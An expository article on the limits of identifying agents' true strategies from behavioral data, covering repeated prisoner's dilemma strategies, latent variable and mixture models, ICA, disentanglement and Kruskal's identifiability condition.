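# Identifiability limits on recovering true agent strategies from behavioral data

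## What does it mean to recover an agent's true strategy?

A strategy is a rule that specifies an agent's action, or the probability of each action, after every possible history, including histories that never occur. Nobody can observe a strategy directly, so economists who run laboratory games infer strategies from people's moves, and evaluators of AI systems infer them from outputs. Whether this inference can succeed depends on whether the strategy is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of the kind available would single it out from the class of rules under consideration.

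The concept of identifiability developed in economics. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, traces the textbook case to 1915, when Philip Wright noticed that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which sloped upward, was a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. Economists could observe prices and quantities but had to infer the curves that produced them. Games pose the same problem because we observe players' moves but not the rules they use to choose them.

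### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Backhaus and Breitmoser, 2022) scales the payoffs so that each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −l and the defector gets 1 + g, with l and g both positive. In a single round, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. In laboratory versions of the repeated game, each round is followed by another with a fixed probability δ, so a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later.

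A strategy for the repeated game assigns a probability of cooperation to every finite history. Many of the strategies researchers study are "memory-1", meaning that only the last round matters. Five numbers describe such a strategy: the probability of cooperating in the first round, and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the table, c stands for cooperation and d for defection, with the player's own action first, so cd means that the player cooperated and the other player defected.

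| Strategy | Rule | First round | cc | cd | dc | dd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | Cooperate in every round | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always Defect | Defect in every round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for Tat | Cooperate first, then copy the other player's last action | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim Trigger | Cooperate until the first defection, then defect forever | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
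| Semi-Grim | Cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection, otherwise randomize | varies | 1 | q | q | 0 |

The five numbers for Grim Trigger match the verbal rule only if the player never makes a mistake. After an accidental return to mutual cooperation, the memory-1 version would keep cooperating, while the verbal rule requires the player to defect forever. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, introduced Semi-Grim, in which a player cooperates with the same probability q whichever side alone defected in the last round. People's cooperation rates are only close to the 1 and the 0 in the Semi-Grim row. Researchers also use the four deterministic rules as fixed opponents for language models, as in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026).

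Suppose an analyst has a record of ten rounds in which both players always cooperated. Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger all prescribe exactly these moves. In round 11 the opponent defects. If the player cooperates in round 12, only Always Cooperate still fits the record. If the player defects, Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger both still fit, and the analyst can distinguish them only if the opponent cooperates again. A Tit for Tat player would then cooperate in the next round, while a Grim Trigger player would never cooperate again. If the opponent keeps defecting, the two rules fit equally well however long the record is.

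People who read such records tend to pick an answer anyway. *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data* describes an experiment in which participants built models of strategies to fit histories of play. When several strategies fit equally well, participants tended to infer one that punishes defection. That preference came from the participants, since the histories were equally consistent with the other strategies.

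### Latent variable models

A latent variable model makes the inference explicit. Write x for the observed behavior and z for something hidden that helps to produce it. The model has two parts, a distribution p(z) over the hidden quantity and a distribution p(x|z) of behavior for each value of it. Averaging over the hidden quantity gives the distribution that an analyst can observe:

p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz.

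If z is a type, a fixed label for which of K strategies an agent follows, the integral becomes a sum, p(x) = Σₖ πₖ p(x|k), where πₖ is the share of agents of type k. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) uses a model of this kind, with six candidate strategies, to compare how people play against an AI opponent and against another person. The model allows for errors. In the simplest version, a player takes the prescribed action with probability 1 − ε and the opposite action with probability ε. A record that agrees with strategy k in m rounds and disagrees in n rounds then has probability (1 − ε)ᵐεⁿ under that strategy, given the opponent's moves. The analyst chooses the shares and the error rate that make the full set of records most probable.

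*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) explains that training a variational autoencoder, a latent variable model built from neural networks, brings the model's p(x) close to the real distribution of the data. Training gives no general guarantee about p(z) or p(x|z), because a different pair of these distributions may yield the same p(x).

### Identifiability and indeterminacy

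Let θ collect everything unknown in the model, such as the type shares and the behavior of each type. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if different parameters always give different distributions of the data. In symbols,

P(x; θ₁) = P(x; θ₂) for all x implies θ₁ = θ₂.

Two different parameter values are observationally equivalent if they give the same distribution over everything the analyst can observe. A model with such a pair is not identifiable. Identifiability depends on the model and the kind of data, not on the fitting method, so a better algorithm cannot fix the problem.

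Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate non-identifiability with a simulated coin. The program draws a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is above zero. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives heads about 84 percent of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2, so no number of tosses can distinguish the two settings. The ratio can still be recovered, which matters more in practice than the failure to recover μ and σ separately. More generally, a function of the parameters is identifiable if all observationally equivalent versions of the model give it the same value (Dufour and Hsiao, 2006). An analyst can therefore answer one question about a model soundly even when other parts of it cannot be identified.

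Requiring equal distributions to imply exactly equal parameters is usually too strict. If a model has two types, swapping the labels "type 1" and "type 2", along with their shares and rules, changes nothing observable. Theorists call this an indeterminacy and prove identifiability "up to" it, meaning that equal distributions imply parameters that differ at most by a relabeling. The scale of a continuous latent variable can be similarly indeterminate, because doubling the variable and halving its effect also changes nothing observable. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) normalizes the latent variables, which fixes their scale but does not rule out rotations. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) cautions that identifiability up to an indeterminacy is useful only if the set of equivalent parameters is narrow enough to support a conclusion. If the set contained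 both Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger, for example, a researcher could not determine whether a player forgives.

Researchers often have to settle for a weaker guarantee called generic identifiability, which means that the condition holds for all parameter values except a set of measure zero, roughly a set so thin that a randomly chosen value would never fall in it. An error rate ε of exactly one half belongs to such a set. At that rate, every strategy in the table becomes a coin toss, so the data contain no information about the shares of the types, even if those shares can be recovered at other error rates.

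### What there is to recover

"The strategy" can stand for several different targets, and an analyst can settle one and still be unable to settle the next.

The most modest target is the policy on visited histories, meaning the probability of each action after histories that occur in the data. With enough repetitions, observed frequencies reveal it. The full strategy also covers histories that do not occur. For example, Backhaus and Breitmoser's table lists Always Cooperate as (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), although the usual definition has five ones. The two versions differ only in what to do after one's own defection, and a player who always cooperates never reaches those histories. *Data-Driven Dynamic Decision Models* (2016) reports the size of the gap for two other rules. Written as tables of actions and of transitions between hidden states, Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger have ten entries each, and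 strictly deterministic play reveals only six of them.

Knowing the probability of cooperation after every history is not enough to determine whether a player has a hidden type that lasts the whole game. The player could have such a type, drawing one deterministic strategy at random before the game and sticking to it, or could simply randomize afresh in each round. Both can produce the same probabilities because, by Kuhn's theorem, which Backhaus and Breitmoser cite, every lottery over deterministic strategies has an equivalent in round-by-round randomization.

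Some agents also change strategies over time, and recovering the true strategy then means identifying an internal state, the strategy the agent is using at a given time. Backhaus and Breitmoser fit models in which players may switch strategies between games. An analyst could know that a player switches, and know the exact switching probabilities, but still be unable to tell which strategy the player was using in a game of unbroken cooperation.

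Other hidden quantities are continuous. For example, a player's caution and forgiveness might together set their probabilities of cooperation. If the model gives these two factors independent standard normal distributions, the analyst can rotate the pair, adjust the function that turns factors into behavior, and get the same p(x) from factors with different meanings.

Goals and beliefs are the furthest removed from behavioral data. *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) gives an example from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Suppose that a responder treats any share below 0.4 as unfair. Let F measure the responder's dislike of unfair treatment, and I the future gain that the responder expects from a reputation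 for toughness. The responder accepts an unfair share s only if s > F + I. The threshold is 0.2 if F = 0.15 and I = 0.05, and also if the values are swapped, so past games can't distinguish the two cases. But in a game that both players know is the last, only F counts, so a responder with F = 0.15 rejects an offer of 0.1, while one with F = 0.05 accepts it. If F is really 0.15 but the proposer starts out 90 percent confident that it is 0.05, the proposer makes an offer that the responder refuses, and no number of earlier games would have changed the proposer's mind.

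Another difficulty for all these targets is that knowing a population differs from knowing an individual. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a tournament player that keeps a probability for each of four rules its opponent might be following: Tit for Tat, Grim Trigger, Always Cooperate and Always Defect. Suppose the player knows that the true population shares are 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent. After any stretch of error-free mutual cooperation, its probabilities for this opponent are 37.5, 37.5, 25 and 0 percent, and more of the same play will not change them, so the opponent's type remains uncertain even though the player knows the population shares exactly.

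How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, propose judging a model by its task, which is safe if all the parameter values that fit the data equally well give the same result. Predicting the next move in a run of mutual cooperation is safe because the three cooperative rules all give the same answer, but predicting the response to a first defection is not, because the rules then differ.

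### Too little data and the wrong candidates

An analyst can also miss the true strategy because of estimation error, which is separate from identifiability. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, divided inference into two steps. The analyst first infers the distribution of the observations from a finite sample, then uses that distribution to infer the structure that generated it. Estimation errors occur in the first step and shrink as data accumulate. Identifiability concerns only the second step, so Koopmans assumed the distribution was fully known when he studied identifiability.

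A simulation by Backhaus and Breitmoser shows that estimation error can look convincingly like real differences between people. They had 100 simulated people toss the same fair coin four times each, then grouped the people by how often they got heads. Every run produced at least three groups, one near 50 percent and two others near 15 and 85 percent. A mixture model that accounted for the number of tosses correctly found only one kind of coin. Four observations is realistic for strategy data because players may reach some situations, such as the round after a one-sided defection, only a handful of times.

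Misspecification means that the true strategy lies outside the class of models being considered. Backhaus and Breitmoser give an example in which the only candidates are Always Defect and Tit for Tat. The analysis will assign every player to one of them, even if nobody played either. More data makes this worse in one respect, because the estimates converge and look more certain. Identifiability doesn't prevent the error, since the shares of two wrong candidates can still be identifiable.

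The obvious remedy is to consider more candidate strategies, but this can make them harder to identify. *Playing Against the Machine* uses only six, although earlier work had estimated 24, partly because a large set risks overfitting and under-identification when histories are short. More generally, adding structure to a model reduces its indeterminacy, as Xi and Bloem-Reddy show, but each added assumption may be false. Some assumptions are unavoidable, since Lewbel observes that identification requires a model even in a randomized experiment, if only to rule out problems like measurement error and dropout.

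### Two meanings of "true"

Koopmans put the word "true" in quotation marks and used it only to mean the structure that produced the observations, assuming the model contains that structure. Xi and Bloem-Reddy add that talk of recovering true latent factors presupposes that those factors exist. This assumption is easy to grant for a game-playing program, since someone can read its code. For a person, it is less clear that "Tit for Tat" names anything beyond a pattern of behavior.

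Even for a program, recovering the "true" strategy can mean recovering its rule or its mechanism. Two strategies follow the same rule if they prescribe the same action probabilities after every history, but the mechanisms that produce those probabilities can differ. For example, one Tit for Tat program might store the opponent's last move and repeat it, while another keeps a transcript of the whole game and consults the last line. Both follow the same rule, so their moves would not differ against any sequence of opponents. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) explains the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's terms for this distinction. Systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent if they also do so with the same algorithm and functional architecture.

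*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives a mathematical example of two networks that behave alike at one time delay but have different mechanisms. In one network of four units, each unit receives input from the other three, so signals circulate. The other network is a chain in which signals run one way only. In both networks, the output two time steps after an input equals that input with probability 0.578, from all 16 possible starting states. Yet φ, a measure of how far a system's parts are integrated into a whole, is 0.28 bits for the first network and zero for the chain. The networks match only at that delay. They behave differently at a delay of one or three steps, with the chain read at the corresponding unit, so an observer who could vary the delay could tell them apart from their behavior alone.

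## Why can different strategies explain the same behavior?

As with the two networks, an analyst can resolve many ambiguities about strategies by collecting a different kind of observation. Others remain no matter how an agent's moves are sampled, because each possible record is just as probable under one competing explanation as under another.

### Histories that never occur

Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger make the same moves as long as both players cooperate, but one defection by the partner can reveal the difference. In this example, the partner defects in round 4 and then resumes cooperating.

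| Player | Rounds 1–3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | c | d | c | c | c |
| Tit for Tat | c | c | d | c | c |
| Grim Trigger | c | c | d | d | d |

The two strategies first differ in round 6, so a game that ended after round 5 would leave them tied.

A single match reveals very little of a player's full strategy. Before round t, the partner has made t − 1 moves, which can form 2ᵗ⁻¹ different sequences. Over ten rounds, a deterministic strategy must therefore specify 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 decisions, even excluding histories that the player's own earlier choices make impossible. One match shows ten of them. Each of the other 1,013 could be either move, so 2¹⁰¹³ deterministic strategies fit the record. Repeating the match with a partner who makes the same moves reveals no new decisions.

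A partner's accidental defections help distinguish between strategies. If an otherwise cooperative partner defects by mistake in 1 percent of rounds, about 8 percent of ten-round matches will include a defection early enough to separate Tit for Tat from Grim Trigger. With such mistakes, every sequence of partner moves has a positive probability, so unlimited data would reveal the response to all of them. But a particular nine-move sequence with five defections would occur only about once in ten billion matches, so choosing the partner's moves deliberately is much quicker. *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data* used histories designed to distinguish between strategies, and participants succeeded in identifying unconditional, punishing and counting rules.

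### A mixed population or a random player

Suppose half of a population always cooperates and the other half always defects. A researcher who sees one move from each player finds 50 percent cooperation, as if every player had tossed a fair coin. A second move from each player distinguishes the two explanations, because half of the players cooperate twice in the mixed population, but only about a quarter do if everyone tosses a new coin each round.

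But the second move does not prove that the population contains two types. Every player might toss a coin in the first round and then keep repeating their own first move. These players would all follow the same rule, but about half would always cooperate and the rest would always defect, however long the game lasted.

A player using a mixed strategy picks a complete deterministic strategy at random before the game, while a player using a behavior strategy randomizes separately at each decision. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two are equivalent if players have perfect recall, meaning that they remember everything they knew at earlier moves and everything they chose. In the version of the theorem in the textbook *Game Theory* (2015), every mixed strategy in such a game has a behavior strategy that gives the same probability to each way the game could end, whatever strategies the other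 players use. Foo and Schipper point out in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) that Kuhn also proved the converse, which most textbooks leave out: if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavior strategy, the game must have perfect recall.

The behavior strategy cooperates with a probability equal to the share of types that would cooperate next, among those that could have produced the history so far. For example, a single player can imitate the earlier population of 30 percent Tit for Tat, 30 percent Grim Trigger, 20 percent Always Cooperate and 20 percent Always Defect. The player cooperates in the first round with probability 0.8 and continues for as long as both sides cooperate. When the partner first defects, the player cooperates in the next round with probability 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, the share of Always Cooperate among the remaining types. If the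 player defects in that round and the partner goes back to cooperating, only Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger remain. Of these, only Tit for Tat would cooperate next, so the player cooperates with probability 0.5. A million players who all follow this rule produce the same distribution of records as a million players divided among the four types. This equivalence holds against every partner, so no choice of the partner's moves can tell the two populations apart.

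This imitation requires memory. Suppose a player can't remember their first move, and so cooperates with probability p in round 1 and, independently, with probability q in round 2. To match the population that is half Always Cooperate and half Always Defect, the player must never cooperate first and defect second, so p(1 − q) = 0, which means p = 0 or q = 1. But if p = 0 the player never cooperates twice, and if q = 1 the player never defects twice, although each should happen half the time. An analyst who knows that players have no such memory can therefore rule out this alternative to lasting types.

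Labor economists face a similar problem in explaining why people who worked last year are more likely to work this year. Working may have changed them, or they may have been more inclined to work all along. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, a study of women's labor supply, models both previous work experience and unobserved differences between women, and finds that including both affects the results.

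*Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) lists three processes that a researcher using a model with stable types would mistake for types: an effect of past choices on current ones, random influences that carry over between choices, and types that change over time. The model implies that the order of a person's choices in the same situation does not affect their probability, which can be tested by checking whether, for example, ccd, cdc and dcc are equally common. If they are not, the model is wrong, but the test does not show which of the three processes is responsible. Passing the test does not prove that types exist, because the players who toss one coin and then repeat that choice produce only ccc and ddd, and they also pass.

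### Dividing behavior into types and shares

Researchers often have records from several groups, and try to explain the differences between groups by different shares of the same types. Let each column of a matrix P hold the distribution of behavior in one group. Let each column of T hold the distribution of behavior for one type, and each column of Π the shares of the types in one group. Then P = TΠ. But for any invertible matrix S of the right size,

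P = TΠ = (TS)(S⁻¹Π),

because S and S⁻¹ cancel out. The columns of TS are therefore a new set of types, S⁻¹Π gives their shares, and the new factorization fits the data exactly as well as the old one.

Most choices of S produce impossible types, such as one that cooperates with probability 1.6. The columns of all these matrices hold probabilities, so their entries can't be negative and each column must add up to one. If the columns of T add up to one, those of TS do too only if the columns of S add up to one. With K types, this reduces the free entries in S from K² to K² − K. (The columns of S⁻¹ then add up to one automatically, so the shares impose no further equations.) The free entries can't change so much that a probability becomes negative. But if every entry of T and Π is positive, any small enough change to them is still allowed, so the factorization is not unique.

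This example has two types and two groups, and the researcher sees each player respond once to a partner's defection. All three rows imply that 65 percent of group 1 and 35 percent of group 2 cooperate.

| Explanation | Type A cooperates | Type B cooperates | Share of A in group 1 | Share of A in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both types randomize, both groups are mixed | 80% | 20% | 75% | 25% |
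| Both types are deterministic | 100% | 0% | 65% | 35% |
| Each group has only one type | 65% | 35% | 100% | 0% |

To get from the first row to the second, S has 4/3 on its diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere. S can have negative entries because only TS and S⁻¹Π have to be valid probabilities. Apart from swapping the labels, any pair of types fits the data as long as A cooperates at least 65 percent of the time and B at most 35 percent. In each case, the difference between the types' cooperation rates multiplied by the difference between A's shares is 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5 in the first row), so the researcher can learn this product but not either difference.

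Extreme data can remove the ambiguity. If everyone in group 1 cooperates and everyone in group 2 defects, the only possible explanation with two types is that each group consists of one deterministic type. Repeated observations of each agent can also help, if the types differ enough.

### Rotating continuous factors

Continuous factors create a similar problem. In a factor model with Gaussian (normally distributed) factors, only the means and covariances of the data provide information about the model. Hyvärinen and colleagues count about n²/2 different covariances among n observed variables, but n² unknown entries in the matrix that mixes n factors to produce those variables.

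Take again a player's caution z₁ and forgiveness z₂, modeled as independent standard normal variables. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the axes leaves it unchanged. A rotation of 45 degrees gives two new factors:

z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and z₂′ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

These are also independent standard normal variables. Suppose that only forgiveness affects how a player responds to a defection. Forgiveness equals (z₁′ + z₂′)/√2, so the decoder, the part of the model that turns factors into behavior, can calculate it from the new factors and produce exactly the same responses. But both new factors affect the response equally. A player who was one standard deviation above average in both caution and forgiveness is now 1.41 standard deviations above average on the first factor and average on the second.

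If the decoder is linear, the rotation problem disappears when the factors are independent and not Gaussian. Mixtures of independent variables are generally more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so an analyst can recover the originals by searching for the least Gaussian combinations. This method, independent component analysis (ICA), recovers the factors up to their order, sign and scale.

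The ambiguity returns when the decoder is nonlinear. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) proved that the problem always has infinitely many solutions if the function that mixes the factors is unrestricted. Hyvärinen, in *Publications*, summarizes the full paper, published in 1999, as showing that the solution is "highly non-unique" when the data have no temporal structure. The paper also gives an identifiable version, which strongly restricts the nonlinearity.

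In 1952, Georges Darmois found a simple way to construct false factors. Suppose a researcher measures the average offer each player makes in the ultimatum game and the smallest offer each player accepts. Factor 1 is the average offer. Factor 2 is the percentile of the player's smallest acceptable offer among players who make the same average offer. The percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every level of factor 1, so the two factors are independent, and together they reproduce both measurements. The researcher could also have started with the smallest acceptable offer, or with some combination of the two measurements, and obtained a different pair of independent factors. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes that the construction gives independent factors even if the true ones were dependent. Finding independent factors is therefore not evidence that they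 are the real ones.

Khemakhem and colleagues use these ideas to show that any model with an unconditional prior, meaning a single distribution p(z) for every observation, is unidentifiable when the decoder can be a general nonlinear function. Their proof transforms the latent variables into independent Gaussian ones, which Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed is always possible, then rotates them and reverses the first transformation. The resulting variables have the same distribution as the original ones, but their values for each agent are generally different, and the decoder can undo the change. The argument holds for any p(z), including one with dependent latent variables. Khemakhem and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the distribution of the latent variables depend on an observed auxiliary variable, such as time.

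### Random seeds and disentanglement

Machine learning researchers call a representation "disentangled" if changing one real factor, such as the position of an object in an image, changes only one of its coordinates. By 2018, they had developed several variational autoencoders meant to learn such representations from unlabeled images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that this is impossible without further assumptions in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). For any two or more independent continuous latent variables, infinitely many transformations preserve their joint distribution but make every new variable depend on every old one. A representation that is disentangled with respect to the old variables is entangled with respect to the new ones, and no one can tell from the images alone which set generated them.

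Despite the theorem, the methods might still work in practice if real data have helpful structure. To check, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets whose true factors were known. They tried six methods, each with six strengths of regularization (the penalty meant to encourage disentanglement), and trained every combination from 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and regularization strength together explained 59 percent. The rest came from the random seed, which often let a run with poor settings score higher than a run with good ones.

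A researcher without access to the true factors also could not reliably pick the good runs. Reconstruction error and the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which a VAE maximizes in training, were not consistently related to disentanglement. Settings that did well on one data set matched or beat a randomly selected model on another only 59.3 percent of the time, even on the same measure of disentanglement. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version with eight data sets, reports the same conclusions about seeds and settings.

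The differences between seeds could also arise because training got stuck in poor solutions, so they do not prove that the models were unidentifiable. The failure of the unsupervised scores is more informative, because researchers have only those scores when the true factors are unknown.

Later work explained why VAEs nevertheless often find meaningful factors. *Embrace the Gap* (Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) showed that when decoder noise is very low, the ELBO favors decoders in which small changes to different factors move the output in perpendicular directions. In the paper's experiments, VAEs recovered the true factors when the data-generating process had this property. The VAEs succeeded because this built-in bias happened to match the data, so a strategy model would benefit only if its factors affected behavior in the same way.

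### More data, better fit and simpler models

Observationally equivalent models assign the same probability to every data set, however large. The kind of data can matter far more than the amount. Observing a million players once each provides no evidence about whether they come from the mixed population of Always Cooperate and Always Defect players or from the population of players who toss a new coin each round. But if ten players are observed twice each and all repeat their first move, the full record is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable in the mixed population, because each repetition is twice as probable there.

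Improving the fit does not help either, because equivalent models fit any data equally well. They also predict new records from the same source equally well. Fit is a better guide once a model is identifiable. In simulations with their own identifiable model, Khemakhem and colleagues found that the ELBO was a good indicator of how accurately each run had recovered the true latent variables.

An analyst can choose between equivalent explanations by preferring the simpler model, but this can easily lead to the wrong choice. Always Cooperate needs one internal state, while Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger need two. An analyst who always picked the rule with the fewest states would label every record of unbroken cooperation Always Cooperate, even when the player was using Grim Trigger. This approach works only if real agents tend to be simple in the same sense. Locatello and colleagues argue similarly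 that a model's bias can select a solution in disentanglement, but the solution is right only if the bias matches the process that generated the data.

It is also not always clear which explanation is simpler. The population of four types needs four short rules and the share of players of each type. The single player who imitates it needs only one rule, but that rule's probabilities depend on the whole history of the game.

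## When can types of agent be separated in pooled data?

The single player who imitates four types has to remember the whole game. An analyst who assumes that players follow simpler rules can exclude such imitators, and may then be able to recover the types and their shares from pooled data, meaning records from many players whose types are unlabeled. The usual tool is a finite mixture, the model of types and shares introduced in the first section. Whether only one mixture fits the data depends largely on how many times the analyst observes each player.

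### Why the third move matters

Suppose players choose independently in every round and cooperate at a rate that depends only on their type. In population 1, half the players cooperate at a rate of 0.8 and half at 0.2. In population 2, 64 percent cooperate at a rate of 0.725 and 36 percent at 0.1.

| Probability that a player | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cooperates once, P(C) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
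| cooperates twice in two moves, P(CC) | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| cooperates three times in three moves, P(CCC) | 0.26 | 0.24425 |

Two observations per player are not enough to distinguish the two populations, even with a billion players. With three observations per player, a few hundred players are usually enough. The clearest sign is the share of players who cooperate exactly twice in three moves, which is 24 percent in population 1 and 28.7 percent in population 2.

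The third move also lets the analyst calculate the types directly. Call the three probabilities m₁, m₂ and m₃, and let s be the sum of the two cooperation rates and p their product. Each rate x then satisfies x² = sx − p. Averaging this equation over the population gives m₂ = sm₁ − p, and multiplying it by x before averaging gives m₃ = sm₂ − pm₁. Solving the pair yields

s = (m₃ − m₁m₂) / (m₂ − m₁²).

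In population 1, the two cooperation rates have sum s = (0.26 − 0.17)/(0.34 − 0.25) = 1 and product p = 0.5 − 0.34 = 0.16, so they are 0.8 and 0.2. The denominator of s is the variance of cooperation rates across players, so the formula fails only if everyone has the same rate. With two moves per player, the analyst has one equation for the two unknowns, s and p, and many pairs of rates fit the data.

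With M types, there are M unknown rates and M − 1 unknown shares, for a total of 2M − 1 unknowns. The order of the moves carries no information here, so T moves give only T independent probabilities, and the analyst needs at least 2M − 1 moves per player. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2006) note in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* that this number is also sufficient if the types have different rates.

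### Kruskal's condition

A type's cooperation rate may also differ between observations, for example because the partner behaves differently in each. What the model still needs is conditional independence: once we know a player's type, one observation provides no further information about the others. The probability of three outcomes u, v and w is then

P(u, v, w) = Σᵢ πᵢ p₁(u|i) p₂(v|i) p₃(w|i),

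where pⱼ(·|i) is the behavior of type i in observation j.

The previous section showed that two observations rarely determine the types, because an analyst can replace the matrix of types T with TS, where S is another matrix, and adjust the shares to compensate. A third observation restricts the choice of S. Splitting the players by their third move gives several two-way tables that contain the same types in different proportions, and the same S must work for every table.

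Joseph Kruskal worked out in the 1970s when only relabeling survives. For each observation j, write a matrix Mⱼ with one row per type, containing that type's probabilities for each outcome. The Kruskal rank Iⱼ of this matrix is the largest number such that every set of Iⱼ rows is linearly independent. If all r types have positive shares and

I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2,

the data determine the shares and the behavior of every type up to relabeling. In population 1, the rows for each move are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). Neither is a multiple of the other, so each matrix has Kruskal rank 2, and the sum of 6 just meets the requirement for two types.

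Three types need a sum of 8, which three binary moves cannot supply, because rows with two entries have a Kruskal rank of at most 2. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, solved this by grouping moves. A pair of moves has four possible outcomes, so its matrix can have rank 3. Two pairs and a single move then give 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, so five moves are enough. In general, they proved that r types are generically identifiable from

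2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1

binary observations, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. That is three observations for two types, five for three or four types, seven for up to eight types, and only 15 for a hundred.

Comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns can wrongly suggest that types can be separated. Three types observed in four binary moves have 14 unknown parameters, and the data provide 15 independent probabilities. But Allman and colleagues cite an example by the statistician Leo Goodman in which the distributions this model can produce form a set with only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter values fit the same data.

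Four types with constant cooperation rates need seven moves, by the earlier count, although five are enough under the general formula. Both counts are correct because the formula holds only generically, and models with constant rates form a set of measure zero among models whose rates can vary from move to move. An analyst who adds a restriction for simplicity may therefore choose a model to which the formula does not apply. Allman and colleagues checked that their result still holds when the shares are fixed in advance, which statisticians often do by setting them all equal.

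Another exception occurs when two types behave identically, because an analyst can then recover only their combined share. Randomly chosen types would never behave identically, but Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat do whenever the partner always cooperates.

### Players who respond to each other

Simple conditional independence fails when players interact. Suppose two Tit for Tat players meet, and one defects by mistake in round 4. The other copies the defection in round 5, the first copies it back in round 6, and so on. The first player's moves in rounds 4 and 6 are linked even when we know the player's type. A model that assumes independence would have to add types to account for the link.

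Allowing for such links can create new ambiguities. Allman, Rhodes and colleagues (2014), in *Parameter identifiability of discrete Bayesian networks with hidden variables*, studied models of up to five binary variables, in which one hidden variable influences all the others and the observed variables may also influence each other. In some of these models, four different parameter settings generically produce the same data. Swapping the labels of the two hidden states turns each setting into one of the others, so the four settings amount to two substantively different explanations.

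An experimenter can restore independence by using a scripted partner and treating each match as a single observation. Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger produce four different records against the partner from the earlier table, who defects only in round 4 of seven. If errors are rare, the four distributions over records are linearly independent, so each match has Kruskal rank 4. The ranks of three matches sum to 12, more than the 10 that four types require. This works only if players start each match afresh and keep the same type. If players change type between matches, the analysis needs a hidden Markov model instead.

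### Sorting trajectories

When nobody can script the partner's moves, an analyst may have to work with trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The next state depends only on the current state in a Markov chain, and on both the current state and an action in a Markov decision process. For an evaluator playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma against unknown agents, the state can be the last round's outcome and the action can be the evaluator's next move. The next state then consists of that move and the agent's move, so agents with different memory-1 strategies appear as different decision processes.

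*Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs* (Kausik, Tan and Tewari, 2022) gives an algorithm for sorting such trajectories when the number of types, K, is known. For each trajectory and each state–action pair, it makes two estimates of the next-state probabilities, using stretches of the trajectory far enough apart to be almost independent. It multiplies the two estimates and averages the products over many trajectories, which cancels most of the sampling noise. The K strongest directions in the average approximate the space that contains the types' true probabilities. The algorithm then projects each trajectory's estimates onto this space, measures the distance between every pair of trajectories, and groups those that are close together. An optional refinement uses expectation–maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating each trajectory's type and re-estimating the types. Finally,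 the algorithm estimates each group's transition probabilities and uses them to label the remaining trajectories.

The guarantee requires that, for every pair of types, some state–action pair occurs with a frequency of at least α under both types and leads to next-state probabilities that are at least Δ apart. Tit for Tat and the memory-1 version of Grim Trigger differ only after a round in which the agent defected and the evaluator cooperated. Such a round never occurs if the evaluator always cooperates and nobody makes mistakes. If the evaluator chooses its move by coin toss each round, it occurs in a quarter of rounds against Tit for Tat and in about half against Grim Trigger.

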